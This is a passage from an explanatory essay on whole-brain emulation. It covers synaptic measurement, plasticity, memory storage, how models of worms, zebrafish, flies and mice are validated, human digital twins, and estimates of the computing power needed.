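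Older recordings from a deeper layer of rat cortex look less favourable. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reports that responses there varied 20-fold but were only weakly related to the number of synapses or their position. The researchers concluded from simulations that most of the variation came from release probability, the chance that a spike makes a synapse release its transmitter. But their dye obscured the synapses' fine structure, so they could not properly test whether size mattered. They may also have miscounted the synapses, because when Schuhknecht checked with an electron microscope, most of the contacts that looked like synapses under a light microscope were not.

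Even a good estimate of a connection's average strength would not show how often it fails to respond to a spike. Suppose a connection has N sites that can release transmitter, each site independently does so with probability p when a spike arrives, and each release adds q millivolts. The average response is Npq. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* (de Kock and Feldmeyer, 2023) reports a median of 0.5 millivolts in recordings from humans and laboratory animals. Four sites with p = 0.5 and q = 0.25 would produce that average, and so would two sites with p = 0.25 and q = 1. But the first connection fails to respond to about 6 percent of spikes, and the second to about 56 percent.

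Size may help here too, since Schuhknecht found that larger synapses tended to belong to connections with a higher release probability (r = 0.62). De Kock and Feldmeyer's survey found that synaptic strength was remarkably consistent across species and varied mostly with which cell types were connected, which suggests that animal experiments could supply reasonable averages for human cells. An average for a cell type might be accurate enough for many synapses, but it won't be enough for those that store part of someone's memory.

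In the fly's visual system, wiring alone predicts some of the cells' responses but not others. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, gave a model the measured connections and trained its unknown parameters until it could detect motion. With random parameters, the model still correctly predicted whether cells preferred light or dark, but it needed the training to predict which direction of motion they preferred. Few parts of a human brain have a job as easy to specify as detecting motion, so modellers will often have no comparable task to train on.

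### From milliseconds to weeks

Neuroscientists understand spikes best. The standard equation for a patch of membrane has been in use since the 1950s:

C dV/dt = I − Σ g_i (V − E_i)

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, I is the incoming current, and each kind of channel i pulls the voltage V towards its own value E_i. The conductances g_i change as the channels open and close, which is how a spike starts and stops. Experimenters can inject current into a cell, watch its voltage and fit the equation within minutes. But they don't know how many channels each cell in a particular brain has, or where those channels are. They also disagree about how finely a model should divide a neuron's branches. Even worm neurons can handle separate signals in separate parts of the cell.

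Synapses change strength over tenths of a second to seconds because of their recent activity. In a simple model, a spike releases a fraction u of the available transmitter. If the next spike arrives before the supply recovers, it produces a response half as large as the first when u is 0.5, and 90 percent as large when u is 0.1. In some synapses, calcium left over from the first spike increases u, and the response grows.

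Researchers measure this short-term plasticity by stimulating an axon twice in quick succession and dividing one response by the other. Recording from pairs of cells is the most reliable method, but it usually captures only one or a few of a neuron's connections. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike* therefore used another method, stimulating what were probably single axons at several places around a neuron in mouse cortex. Nobody could repeat that for every synapse in a brain, so an emulation needs a way to infer u from cell type, synapse size or proteins.

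Long-term plasticity takes minutes to hours to develop, and its effects can last far longer. Researchers can produce it in the laboratory with standard patterns of stimulation, and some of the resulting changes are visible. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* reviews evidence that spines grow when the synapses on them strengthen. Modellers have equations that fit the results of particular protocols, but they do not know whether the same equations hold for the irregular activity of an animal in everyday life, when dopamine, stress hormones and sleep also affect what it learns. These influences act through enzymes, gene expression and protein synthesis, which a rule based only on spikes does not represent.

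The wiring itself changes over days and weeks. Light microscopy of living animals' brains has shown spines appearing, disappearing and changing size. It can image the same spine repeatedly, but it shows only the spine's rough shape, and only where light can reach. Electron microscopy shows far more detail, but it destroys the tissue, so it can image a spine only once.

A second scan therefore has to come from a different animal, and comparing the two can miss the changes. If the synapses in a region exchanged sizes over a week, half growing and half shrinking, scans of one group of animals before the week and another group after it would find the same distribution of sizes, even though every synapse had changed. To learn the rule, a researcher has to know what a given synapse was like beforehand, what signals it received, and how it changed. Watching spines in a living animal and then scanning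 the same tissue provides a rough history and one detailed endpoint, which is probably the best that current methods can do in an intact brain.

Most brain models hold long-term synaptic strengths fixed, which avoids the problem. An emulation built this way would be frozen. It could react and perhaps hold a conversation, but it could not form lasting memories. People with severe amnesia can do as much, and their families still recognise them. A frozen emulation might be enough for a brief consultation or some neuroscience experiments, but it would be a poor researcher and would not have much of a life after the first day.

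### Whether a scan would contain the memories

Even a frozen emulation needs the original's existing memories, so the scan must record whatever stores them. If memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, a sufficiently detailed scan should contain them. Some evidence supports this view of memory. Synapses grow as they strengthen, and *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that large synapses outlast small ones regardless of activity. Some researchers have proposed that large synapses hold long-term memories.

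The same review reports that synapses also change size considerably on their own. A memory that lasts decades can't depend on the exact size of one synapse if that size drifts from week to week. Some theorists therefore think memories are stored in the pattern of connections across a network. That pattern would still be part of the brain's structure, and spreading a memory over many synapses might make it easier to preserve, since measurement errors in single synapses would matter less. The memory would be harder to read, and a scan could contain one that nobody knew how to find, but in principle an emulation could use it without anyone decoding it.

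A direct test would be to read a memory from a scan. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, and a group called Aspirational Neuroscience have organized a journal club around the Memory Decoding Challenge, which is to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. Success would show that the map held at least that memory, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory might be missing from the map or the researchers might not know how it is encoded.

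### The argument from drugs and genes

If small chemical differences change how people think, small mistakes in an emulation's chemistry might change how it thinks. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories. Antidepressants that act on serotonin can alter emotional responses, and a night without sleep makes it harder to retain what was learned. Some researchers have linked a common variant of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in thinking, though the reported effects are small and have not replicated reliably. An emulation whose learning rules were slightly wrong might resemble the original person on the first day and then become forgetful, emotionally flat or erratic.

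The usual reply is that people remain themselves through all of this. Someone who starts taking an antidepressant still recognizes her children and knows how to do her job, and her friends may not notice any change. If a brain can tolerate a drug that reaches every synapse of a certain type, an emulation ought to tolerate slight errors in how it models those synapses.

People tolerate many small changes to their neurons, but the familiar examples, drugs and common gene variants, are a biased sample. Regulators approve drugs that people can tolerate, and some gene variants are common partly because they do little harm. An emulation's errors would not have been screened for harm in either way. Other small changes are disastrous, such as mutations in a single sodium channel gene that can cause severe epilepsy from infancy.

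The brain also compensates for a drug's effects. Cells adjust their receptors, and a neuron that becomes too active tends to weaken its inputs. As a rough illustration, suppose a faulty rule adds one percentage point of excess strength to certain synapses each day. Without correction, the error reaches 365 points after a year. If other processes remove a tenth of the accumulated error each day, it levels off at about 10 points, where the daily addition equals the daily correction. A person on medication has these stabilising processes, but an emulation has them only if its builders included them and got them roughly right, and they are among the slower processes that researchers understand least.

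So the reply works fairly well for a frozen emulation, or one that runs for an afternoon with small errors in its synapses, but it is much weaker for one that must keep learning for years. Nobody has run an emulation long enough to find out how its errors behave, and the medical evidence comes from brains that can still correct their own errors.

### What it might cost to measure the rules

One way to learn the slow rules is to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a known way, wait for a set time, then fix them and measure what changed. Each measurement destroys the cell, so every waiting time needs a new cell. A rough estimate posted on an online forum, in an appendix largely written by an AI model, is that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

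The arithmetic is mostly right. At $30 to $100 each, a million measurements cost $30 million to $100 million, and equipment adds $20 million to $40 million. A microscope that takes half an hour per measurement and runs for 8,500 of the year's 8,760 hours can complete about 17,000 a year, so finishing within a year requires about 60 microscopes. If they ran half the time, the project would need 60 more, which at $200,000 to $500,000 each would add $12 million to $30 million. At the same prices, a hundred million measurements cost $3 billion to $10 billion, and equipment adds $2 billion to $4 billion, so the total stays below $10 billion only if buying in bulk keeps the price per measurement well under $100.

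The prices are less certain than the multiplication, because nobody has run such a programme at this scale. Neurons also take one to three months to mature in a dish, and more money would not speed this up. And because cells in a dish are outside an animal's body, the rules learned from them might not apply in a brain.

The largest uncertainty is how many measurements would be needed. If there are 1,000 kinds of neuron, and researchers test each with ten patterns of input, in ten chemical conditions, at ten waiting times, they would need a million measurements without repeats. Ten repeats and ten starting states for each cell would raise the total to a hundred million. Far fewer might be enough if the kinds of neuron fall into a few families with similar rules, but even a hundred million could be too few if neighbouring cells change one another's rules.

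Researchers could use the same results for different people, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which it changes. But the neurons in the dish would carry particular people's genes, and if common genetic variants alter the rules enough to affect how someone learns, researchers would have to repeat part of the work with cells from the person who wanted to be copied.

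## How closely do existing models match real brains?

Nobody yet knows how many rules about neurons an emulation needs, and measuring them all in advance would be expensive. Researchers can instead build a model with the detail they already have and compare it with the animal, but they have not agreed on a standard for that comparison. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping brains, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no consensus on what "good enough" means. Some researchers think functional data are enough, he says, while others insist on biophysical accuracy.

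### What would count as a match

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that an emulation's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. For a single neuron, experimenters can put a number on this. They show an animal the same film clip many times and record the neuron, whose response varies from one showing to the next. Suppose S is the variance that the clip accounts for and N is the variance left over. A model that computed the clip's effect perfectly would still have a correlation with any single response of only

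r = √(S / (S + N))

If S and N are equal, the best possible score is about 0.71. A model that scores 0.7 on such a neuron explains almost all of the variance that any model could, but the same score on a neuron with very little noise would leave about half of the variance unexplained. A published correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the best possible score for comparison.

A flexible model can also do well by memorising how a neuron responds to a familiar clip, so researchers test the model on data held out of training. This data may be a later stretch of the same recording, which is an easy test, or responses to a kind of stimulus that never appeared in training, which is a much harder one.

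Perturbation is an even stricter test. Researchers silence a neuron, or make it fire, and check whether the same change in the model has the same effects. This can reveal when a model produces the right activity through the wrong connections.

In 2023, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed a behavioural test called the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to deal with its surroundings as skilfully as the real animal does. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, for example. The test can catch errors that look small in a neural recording but make a body fall over. However, an AI controller that works nothing like a beaver's brain could also pass, so the test cannot by itself distinguish an emulation from a simulation.

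Zanichelli and colleagues instead ask whether a model has the components it needs to count as an emulation. In their table of requirements, a "minimal brain emulation" needs a complete connectome with verified synapses, diverse cell types, connections that can grow and disappear, neurons divided into compartments, and interacting systems of neuromodulation. It also needs a time resolution of microseconds and a scope close to the whole body. Separate scales describe what the model does, including whether its behaviour holds up in new situations and whether its learning lasts for seconds, days or years.

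They also scored published models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were missing from all of them. The list is demanding for a minimal standard, and a model could fall well short of it and still predict an animal's behaviour.

### The worm

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to build a working simulation of a worm from the oldest wiring diagram of a nervous system. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the programmers connected models of neurons, some with individual ion channels, to a model of the worm's muscles and body. They had direct recordings of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they estimated the others from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but its nervous system receives no signals back from its body, and it cannot yet learn or find food by smell.

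BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates a worm's neurons, body and surroundings interacting in a closed loop. It has 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses an attractive chemical and moves towards it in a realistic zigzag. When the team removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, the worm moved forward less well, so the neural model contributes to the behaviour.

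The model matches real neurons less closely. Zhao's team checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest by functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between simulated neurons resembled those in calcium recordings, which track activity with glowing molecules. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about √0.076, or 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the team tuned the synapses to these data, the error measures how well the model fits them, not how well it would predict new data.

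Simeon and colleagues skipped the biology and trained neural networks to forecast calcium recordings from 284 worms. They trained on the first half of each recording and tested on the second, so the test involved no new animals. The forecasts were good for up to about 20 seconds. With one type of network, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. If a forecast nine times as long needs an error nine times as small, the data must grow by a factor of

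2^(log 9 / log 1.57) ≈ 29

Simeon's team arrived at a similar figure. Forecasting about two minutes of activity in this way would take recordings from more than 8,000 worms.

The 1986 wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans is incomplete and has still not led to a full emulation. It combines sections from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Later maps show that up to 40 or 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Researchers could not switch the worm's neurons on with light until 2005, and it is still difficult to track individual cells because the worm's body constantly bends. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes each. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, some of which act within seconds, and no simulation includes them.

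The work was also scattered. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, has argued that worm research needs something like the Allen Institute, a large neuroscience laboratory in Seattle where specialists work on shared projects. The failures so far are weak evidence that emulation would fail even with good measurements of the worm, because nobody has had those measurements.

### Predicting a fish's brain

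Zebrafish larvae are transparent for their first week or two, so a microscope can image most of their roughly 100,000 neurons. Google Research (2025) and its partners at HHMI Janelia and Harvard recorded about 70,000 of them in one larva. For two hours, the fish watched moving stripes, flashes and other patterns in nine tasks while its head was held still in gel. ZAPBench, a benchmark based on this recording, requires a model to predict the next 30 seconds of activity in every recorded neuron. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and recorded activity over all neurons and time steps.

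The first models did better than simple guesses, such as assuming that each neuron stays at its average, but could still be improved a lot. Most used one activity trace per neuron. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* describes a model that outperforms those methods by predicting the microscope's three-dimensional video directly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model's advantage appeared when it had only a short stretch of past activity, and largely vanished with a longer one. In the one task that the developers kept out of training, the model generalised better to the next time step than to later ones. Training it first on two other fish did not help.

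*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a search in which a language model writes and revises forecasting programs. The best program it found beat every other method on ZAPBench, including the video model, except at predicting a single step ahead.

*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports seemingly even more accurate forecasts, with an average error below 0.02 when predicting each neuron's probability of spiking at the next step from four seconds of past activity. The published traces follow both brief and sustained bursts, but the error figure means little without the average spiking probability. If that average were 0.02, a model that always predicted zero would also have an error of 0.02.

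Some zebrafish models start from mechanisms instead. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in one larva's brainstem, including the circuit that holds the eyes in position, and simulated them as a simple linear network. The network correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. Liu and colleagues built simZFish, a simulated larva with two cameras for eyes, seven body segments and a network that controls swimming. Real larvae swim along with a moving background to avoid drifting, and simZFish does too. Liu's team also put the network into a robot, which held its place in flowing water using only vision.

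### When good predictions come from wrong models

Nobody can check whether an accurate forecasting model works the way a living fish's brain does, because nobody knows all of the brain's mechanisms. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, avoided this problem by treating simZFish as if it were the animal. They recorded 36 units of its neural circuit for a total of 400 seconds, under four patterns of visual motion, and kept one pattern out of training. A language model then wrote and refined programs to predict the activity, much as in the ZAPBench search.

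The best program predicted the familiar patterns more accurately than standard forecasting methods, but it failed on the new one. To see why, the researchers calculated how a small change in each unit affects every other unit a moment later:

J_ij = ∂a_i(t) / ∂a_j(t−1)

Here a_i(t) is the activity of unit i at time t, and J_ij is positive if unit j excites unit i and negative if it inhibits it. The program's influences did not match those in the simulated fish. It had relied on statistical regularities that held only for the training patterns. The researchers then gave the search a wiring diagram showing which connections existed, but not their signs or strengths. With the diagram, the search found a model that had the correct signs and nearly correct strengths and also worked on the new pattern.

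Without the visual input, the simulated fish's true equations predicted its activity worse than a method that carried the recent average forward. A circuit with no input stops being active, but the recorded fish had been watching moving stripes throughout. When the input was restored, the error fell almost to zero. The video model for ZAPBench uses only past brain activity, so a correct model of the brain could predict worse than a crude one if both were limited to the same data.

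The simulated circuit is tiny, though, and Lueckmann and colleagues could observe every unit and input, which is impossible in a living fish. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence that good forecasts can mislead than that a wiring diagram will solve the problem. Google's planned connectome of the ZAPBench fish should let researchers test whether it does.

### The fruit fly

The most successful whole-brain model so far is of a fly. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues used the wiring of an adult fly to simulate more than 127,000 point neurons and 50 million synapses. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, almost everything in the model came from the map. The effect of neuron j on neuron i was, in essence,

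w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, and s_j is +1 or −1, depending on whether software predicted that j's transmitter excites or inhibits. W, the strength of a single synapse, was the same everywhere in the brain, and it was the only value that the team fitted. They chose it so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second drove a motor neuron for the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, to about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

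The team then simulated feeding and antenna grooming. They activated and silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies. Of the 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. The simulations also led to a new hypothesis that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. A companion study used the model to identify the circuits that make a fly stop walking in different situations.

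This result is evidence against the view that wiring reveals nothing useful about function. The tests included perturbation, and the model had only one adjustable number, which left little room to fit it to the answers. But the team set that number using the feeding circuit, so the grooming results are more independent evidence. Many of the tests checked whether a neuron was necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, which is a coarser question than when and how fast it fires. Philip Shiu is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors, so their judgement that the results are "encouraging" does not come from outsiders.

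Feeding and grooming are also favourable cases for the model, because signals run fairly directly from a sense organ to a muscle. The simulated neurons are silent until stimulated, while some real ones fire spontaneously. The model treats dopamine and serotonin as plain excitation and leaves out gap junctions. It also doesn't represent hunger, which makes a real fly readier to eat.

Cowley and colleagues used behaviour to model the brain, roughly as the lo-fi uploaders propose. They filmed 459 pairs of courting flies after silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in the males, and trained a network to predict each male's movements and song from what he saw. When a male lacked a working cell type, they switched off the matching unit in the network. They did not train the network on neural recordings, yet its units' activity correlated with the responses of real neurons at about 0.35. It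 is hard to say how good that is without a noise ceiling, but researchers can evidently learn something about individual cell types from behaviour if they also interfere with those cells.

None of these brain models has a body of its own. Other teams have built detailed bodies with simpler controllers. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments and follows scent trails around obstacles. Vaxenburg and colleagues' simulated fly walks and flies like a real one, controlled by an artificial neural network trained through imitation and reward. Researchers have started to combine the two approaches, and NeuroMechFly now uses a connectome-based model of the visual system to follow another fly.

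Claims to have put a fly brain into a simulated body need careful reading, because the body may have a trained controller that can already make it walk. The brain model may then only have to signal when to start and which way to turn. A convincing demonstration would include a control test that shuffles only the connections in the brain model. If the fly still walks, grooms and feeds, the connectome was not responsible for those behaviours. The original model should also produce behaviours that nobody used to tune the link between brain and body.

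Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, finds the early connectome-based models promising. She says the challenge will be to model a whole brain in the same way, when nobody knows what most of its circuits do.

### Mouse cortex and the Blue Brain Project

The best-known mouse models copy what neurons do but not how they are connected. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes one such model, of the visual cortex, built by researchers at Stanford Medicine and elsewhere. They trained it on large sets of recordings from mice, and it can predict how the neurons will respond to new images and videos. The researchers hope to try out experiments on it.

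Predicting responses to unfamiliar stimuli is better evidence of accuracy than predicting activity under familiar conditions, as the simulated zebrafish showed. The model simulates some visual neurons well, as its makers intended, but it covers only the part of the brain that handles vision, and its success with images does not establish that silencing one of its units would have the same effect as silencing a neuron.

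Other groups build models of cortex from its parts. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports on a mouse cortex model that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model, called it a technical milestone that makes much larger models look achievable. His claim is about computing, and a model can run without errors even if its neurons don't behave like real ones.

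The most famous attempt to simulate a brain is the neuroscientist Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project. In 2009 Markram said in a TED talk that he could simulate a human brain on supercomputers within ten years. A film-maker who followed the project for the next decade writes in Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain* that after about three years, visitors could watch a spectacular animation of a square millimetre of simulated rat brain, but the project had made little progress towards a human one. Markram and others then proposed a larger effort, the Human Brain Project, and won a billion euros from the European Union. A year later, more than 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its central approach to simulating a brain and to Markram's leadership.

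The Human Brain Project did not produce a simulated human brain, but it did produce other useful results. The newsletter Cortex Signals, in *EBRAINS*, describes the project's main legacy as the digital platform of that name, where researchers share brain data and models. Zekert's *Digital Twin Approaches Enabled by Cutting-Edge Brain Modelling Advances* describes another result, personalised models for people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Researchers use MRI scans to map a patient's brain network and simulate how seizures arise in it, which may help surgeons decide whether and where to operate.

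While making his film, the director asked the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung about the animation. Seung asked in reply how anybody would know which version was right if the simulated activity had looked different. The director later asked a junior Blue Brain researcher how to find the right kind of variability to build into a simulated brain. She answered that "we can never know what's the right kind of variability".

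"Never" goes too far for activity that researchers can record, since they can repeat a stimulus and measure how much the responses vary. But getting each neuron's variability right is not enough, because neurons vary together. If n neurons each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 10,000 neurons have a pairwise correlation of only 0.01, the variance of their total activity is about 100 times as large as it would be if they varied independently. A model that gave every neuron the right amount of independent noise would therefore produce total activity that varied far too little. To measure such correlations, researchers must record many neurons at once in the same animal. Some of what looks like noise also has causes that nobody recorded, as in Byrnes's taste example. A model that replaced those causes with random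 numbers could pass Sandberg and Bostrom's noise test and still lack something that guides behaviour.

### Digital twins of people

Much of the current work on human brains aims at digital twins rather than emulations. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* defines a digital twin brain as a model that researchers build from one person's data and update as new measurements come in. Ruohan Zhang, who led a 2026 review of the field, says the question is now how much of an individual living brain researchers can observe and use to constrain a model, rather than how many brain cells a computer can simulate.

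Zhang and her colleagues propose a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which ranks a digital twin by how fine-grained, complete and easy to update its measurements are, rather than by its number of neurons. Since nobody can map every synapse in a living person, they expect human twins to combine detailed electron microscopy of small samples, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI scans of the individual. Most of the fine detail in such a twin would come from other people's brains.

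A model's size has little effect on where it ranks on this scale. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a 2024 platform that can simulate 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The platform uses MRI for individual detail and has reproduced some features of a resting brain's activity. But the review classes current systems as partial counterparts, because they match only selected features and do not track the person over time. A separate 2025 review found that only 18 of 149 medical digital-twin studies met its criteria of being personalised, updated over time and able to predict.

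Personal data improve the fit. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports on models of 6,986 people, each with 90 brain regions. Researchers adjusted each model until it reproduced that person's functional MRI signals, which track changes in blood flow and oxygen that accompany neural activity. Among 2,018 participants, personalised models matched the recordings 12 percent better on average than group models, with improvements for all but 19 people. The model settings that control excitability also correlated weakly (0.27 on average) with the amount of grey matter in each region, which the researchers had not used for fitting. These models may help explain differences between patients, but each modelled region represents many millions of neurons, and the models contain none of the person's memories.

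The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, aims for more detail. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, about 140 hours each. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) explains that participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner will locate brain activity to about a millimetre, and a second machine will track it by the millisecond by measuring the brain's magnetic fields. The team will test its AI model on conditions kept out of training and on other groups' data, and will compare it with simpler models.

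The team hypothesises that a model which matches both kinds of recording, as well as detailed behaviour, will have a higher resolution than either machine and might rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain. However, researchers have identified about 16,000 cells in the best-mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex. If an MRI reading depends on their combined activity, it supplies one equation for 16,000 unknowns. The magnetic recordings and the behaviour add constraints, but far too few to determine every cell's activity. The model has to infer the rest from what it has learned about brains in general. It may well learn realistic patterns this way, and electrode recordings from surgical patients could show whether it has. But it still could not be used to determine which of two neighbouring neurons with similar effects on the signal belonged to a particular memory.

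The Stanford model will also be trained on data from many people, so at first it will represent human brains in general more than any one brain. That suits its purpose of speeding up research and eventually guiding treatment. Researchers can keep checking a digital twin against the living person and correcting it, which they can't do with an emulation because the scan destroys the brain.

### What recording limits mean for the accuracy objection

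Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the best recordings cover about half the neurons in the worm and about 80 percent of the brain in the zebrafish larva. In the fly, air-filled breathing tubes distort the light used for imaging, and one of the best single-cell recordings covers only the upper third of the brain. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain. In people, they can record only tiny regions, in patients who need electrodes for medical reasons.

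Calcium imaging is also slow, usually capturing 1 to 30 images a second, far too few to follow the fastest neurons. A newer method that detects voltage has recorded about 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at over 200 images a second, but the data come from a single fish. Recordings last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still.

Researchers can test the accuracy objection in small animals. The fly results count against its broadest version, that scientists know too little for a whole-brain model to predict anything useful. The worm and zebrafish results support a narrower version, because those models reproduce only one or two behaviours, or forecast activity without revealing its causes. Muir (2026), of the Allen Institute, writes in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function in the next several years. That seems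 plausible for reflexes and simple navigation, provided researchers collect wiring, activity and perturbation data from the same animals.

The evidence is thinner in mice, because the accurate models are not built from wiring and there are few recordings against which to test the large bottom-up models. In humans, researchers have no foreseeable way to check an emulation cell by cell. They would have to rely on rules learned in other animals and test the finished model mainly by its behaviour, but a simulation that only imitated human behaviour could also do well on such tests. The objection remains strong for humans, although it is now partly about proof, since even an accurate emulation would be hard to recognise.

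Researchers have barely tested learning in brain models at any scale. Worms can learn to approach a smell they associate with food, and flies remember being rejected in courtship, but none of the whole-brain models described here has been tested on whether it can form such a memory and keep it until the next day.

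## How much computing power would a human emulation need?

Zanichelli and colleagues quote a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for the computing power needed to run a human emulation in real time. The supercomputer El Capitan reaches about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is enough computing power to run more than a thousand human brains at once if the lower figure is right, but if the higher one is right, El Capitan would need about 18,000 years to simulate one second of one brain.

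### Why the 2008 estimates are so far apart

Both numbers come from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, written at the Future of Humanity Institute, and they differ because they are for different levels of detail. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom counted the items a computer would have to track, then multiplied that count by the operations needed to update each item and the number of updates per second. A brain has far more proteins than synapses, and the proteins change faster, so the total rises steeply as the detail gets finer.

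| Level of detail | Items to track | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Ion channels and voltages | 10^16 variables | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Small molecules | 10^18 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 9. Location of protein complexes | 10^21 variables | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
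| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

These estimates are accurate to the nearest power of ten at best. At level 4, for instance, the roadmap assumes 10 operations per update. Updating 10^15 connections 1,000 times a second would therefore take 10^19 operations per second, not the roadmap's 10^18.

The lowest figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, is for a model that replaces individual neurons with averages over groups of about a thousand. John Fiala, who proposed the levels at the 2007 workshop, thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one brain, and probably level 6 or finer to include everything that contributes to its computation. If he is right, 10^15 is too low for a copy of a particular person. Tracking single molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s, far above the top of the quoted range. Molecular simulations typically cover billionths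 of a second or less, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

Even the workshop's consensus, levels 4 to 6, spans 10^18 to 10^25. In a later forecasting model for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg drew a level at random for each scenario from a distribution centred near level 5.

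### Adding up neurons and synapses

For a more concrete estimate, suppose a brain has N neurons that cost c_N operations per second each, and S synapses that cost c_S each. The total is

C = N × c_N + S × c_S

A human brain has 86 billion neurons (N) and 170 trillion synapses (S). Zanichelli and colleagues use two reference models, both of which update everything 10,000 times a second.

The simpler model uses point neurons. At 0.3 million FLOP/s each, the low end of the range that Zanichelli's team give for a mouse neuron, 86 billion of them need about 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Each synapse produces a response that rises and then fades along a standard curve, called an alpha function. A program can follow this curve with two variables and about four operations per update, so the synapses need

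170 × 10^12 × 4 × 10,000 ≈ 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The synapses account for more than 99 percent of the total. Other published counts of the computation needed for a point neuron are as low as 4,000 FLOP/s, but using them would hardly change the total.

The more detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments with ion channels, which raises the cost to about 3.5 million FLOP/s per neuron and 3 × 10^17 for all of them. Its synapses also have short-term plasticity, so the program tracks how much transmitter each has left and how readily it releases it. That takes about eight operations per update:

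170 × 10^12 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is still about 1.4 × 10^19 after adding the neurons, which contribute only 2 percent of it. By this count, the more detailed model needs only about twice as much computing as the simpler one, although each of its neurons needs more than ten times as much.

This is close to the roadmap's figure for level 4. It is far below the 10^22 for level 5, even though the model includes ion channels, mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for about 10,000 compartments per neuron and this model has five. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly detailed model could need hundreds. If the computing power a neuron needs grows in proportion to its number of compartments, the neurons would need as much as the synapses at about 230 compartments each.

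### Computing only when a spike arrives

Most of those 1.4 × 10^19 operations achieve very little. If a neuron fires once a second, each of its synapses receives one spike in 10,000 updates, and for the rest of the time the program calculates how a few numbers drift back towards their resting values. Event-driven simulation skips these updates. Suppose x is the fraction of a synapse's transmitter that is available, and τ is the time constant of its recovery. After an interval Δ without spikes,

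x(t + Δ) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) × e^(−Δ/τ)

When the next spike arrives, the program uses this formula to bring x up to date in one step, however long the interval was. It does the same for the synapse's other variables, then works out the effect of the spike. The whole procedure takes about 100 operations, compared with 80,000 for a second of regular updates. At an average of one spike per second, the synapses need

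170 × 10^12 × 1 × 100 ≈ 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s

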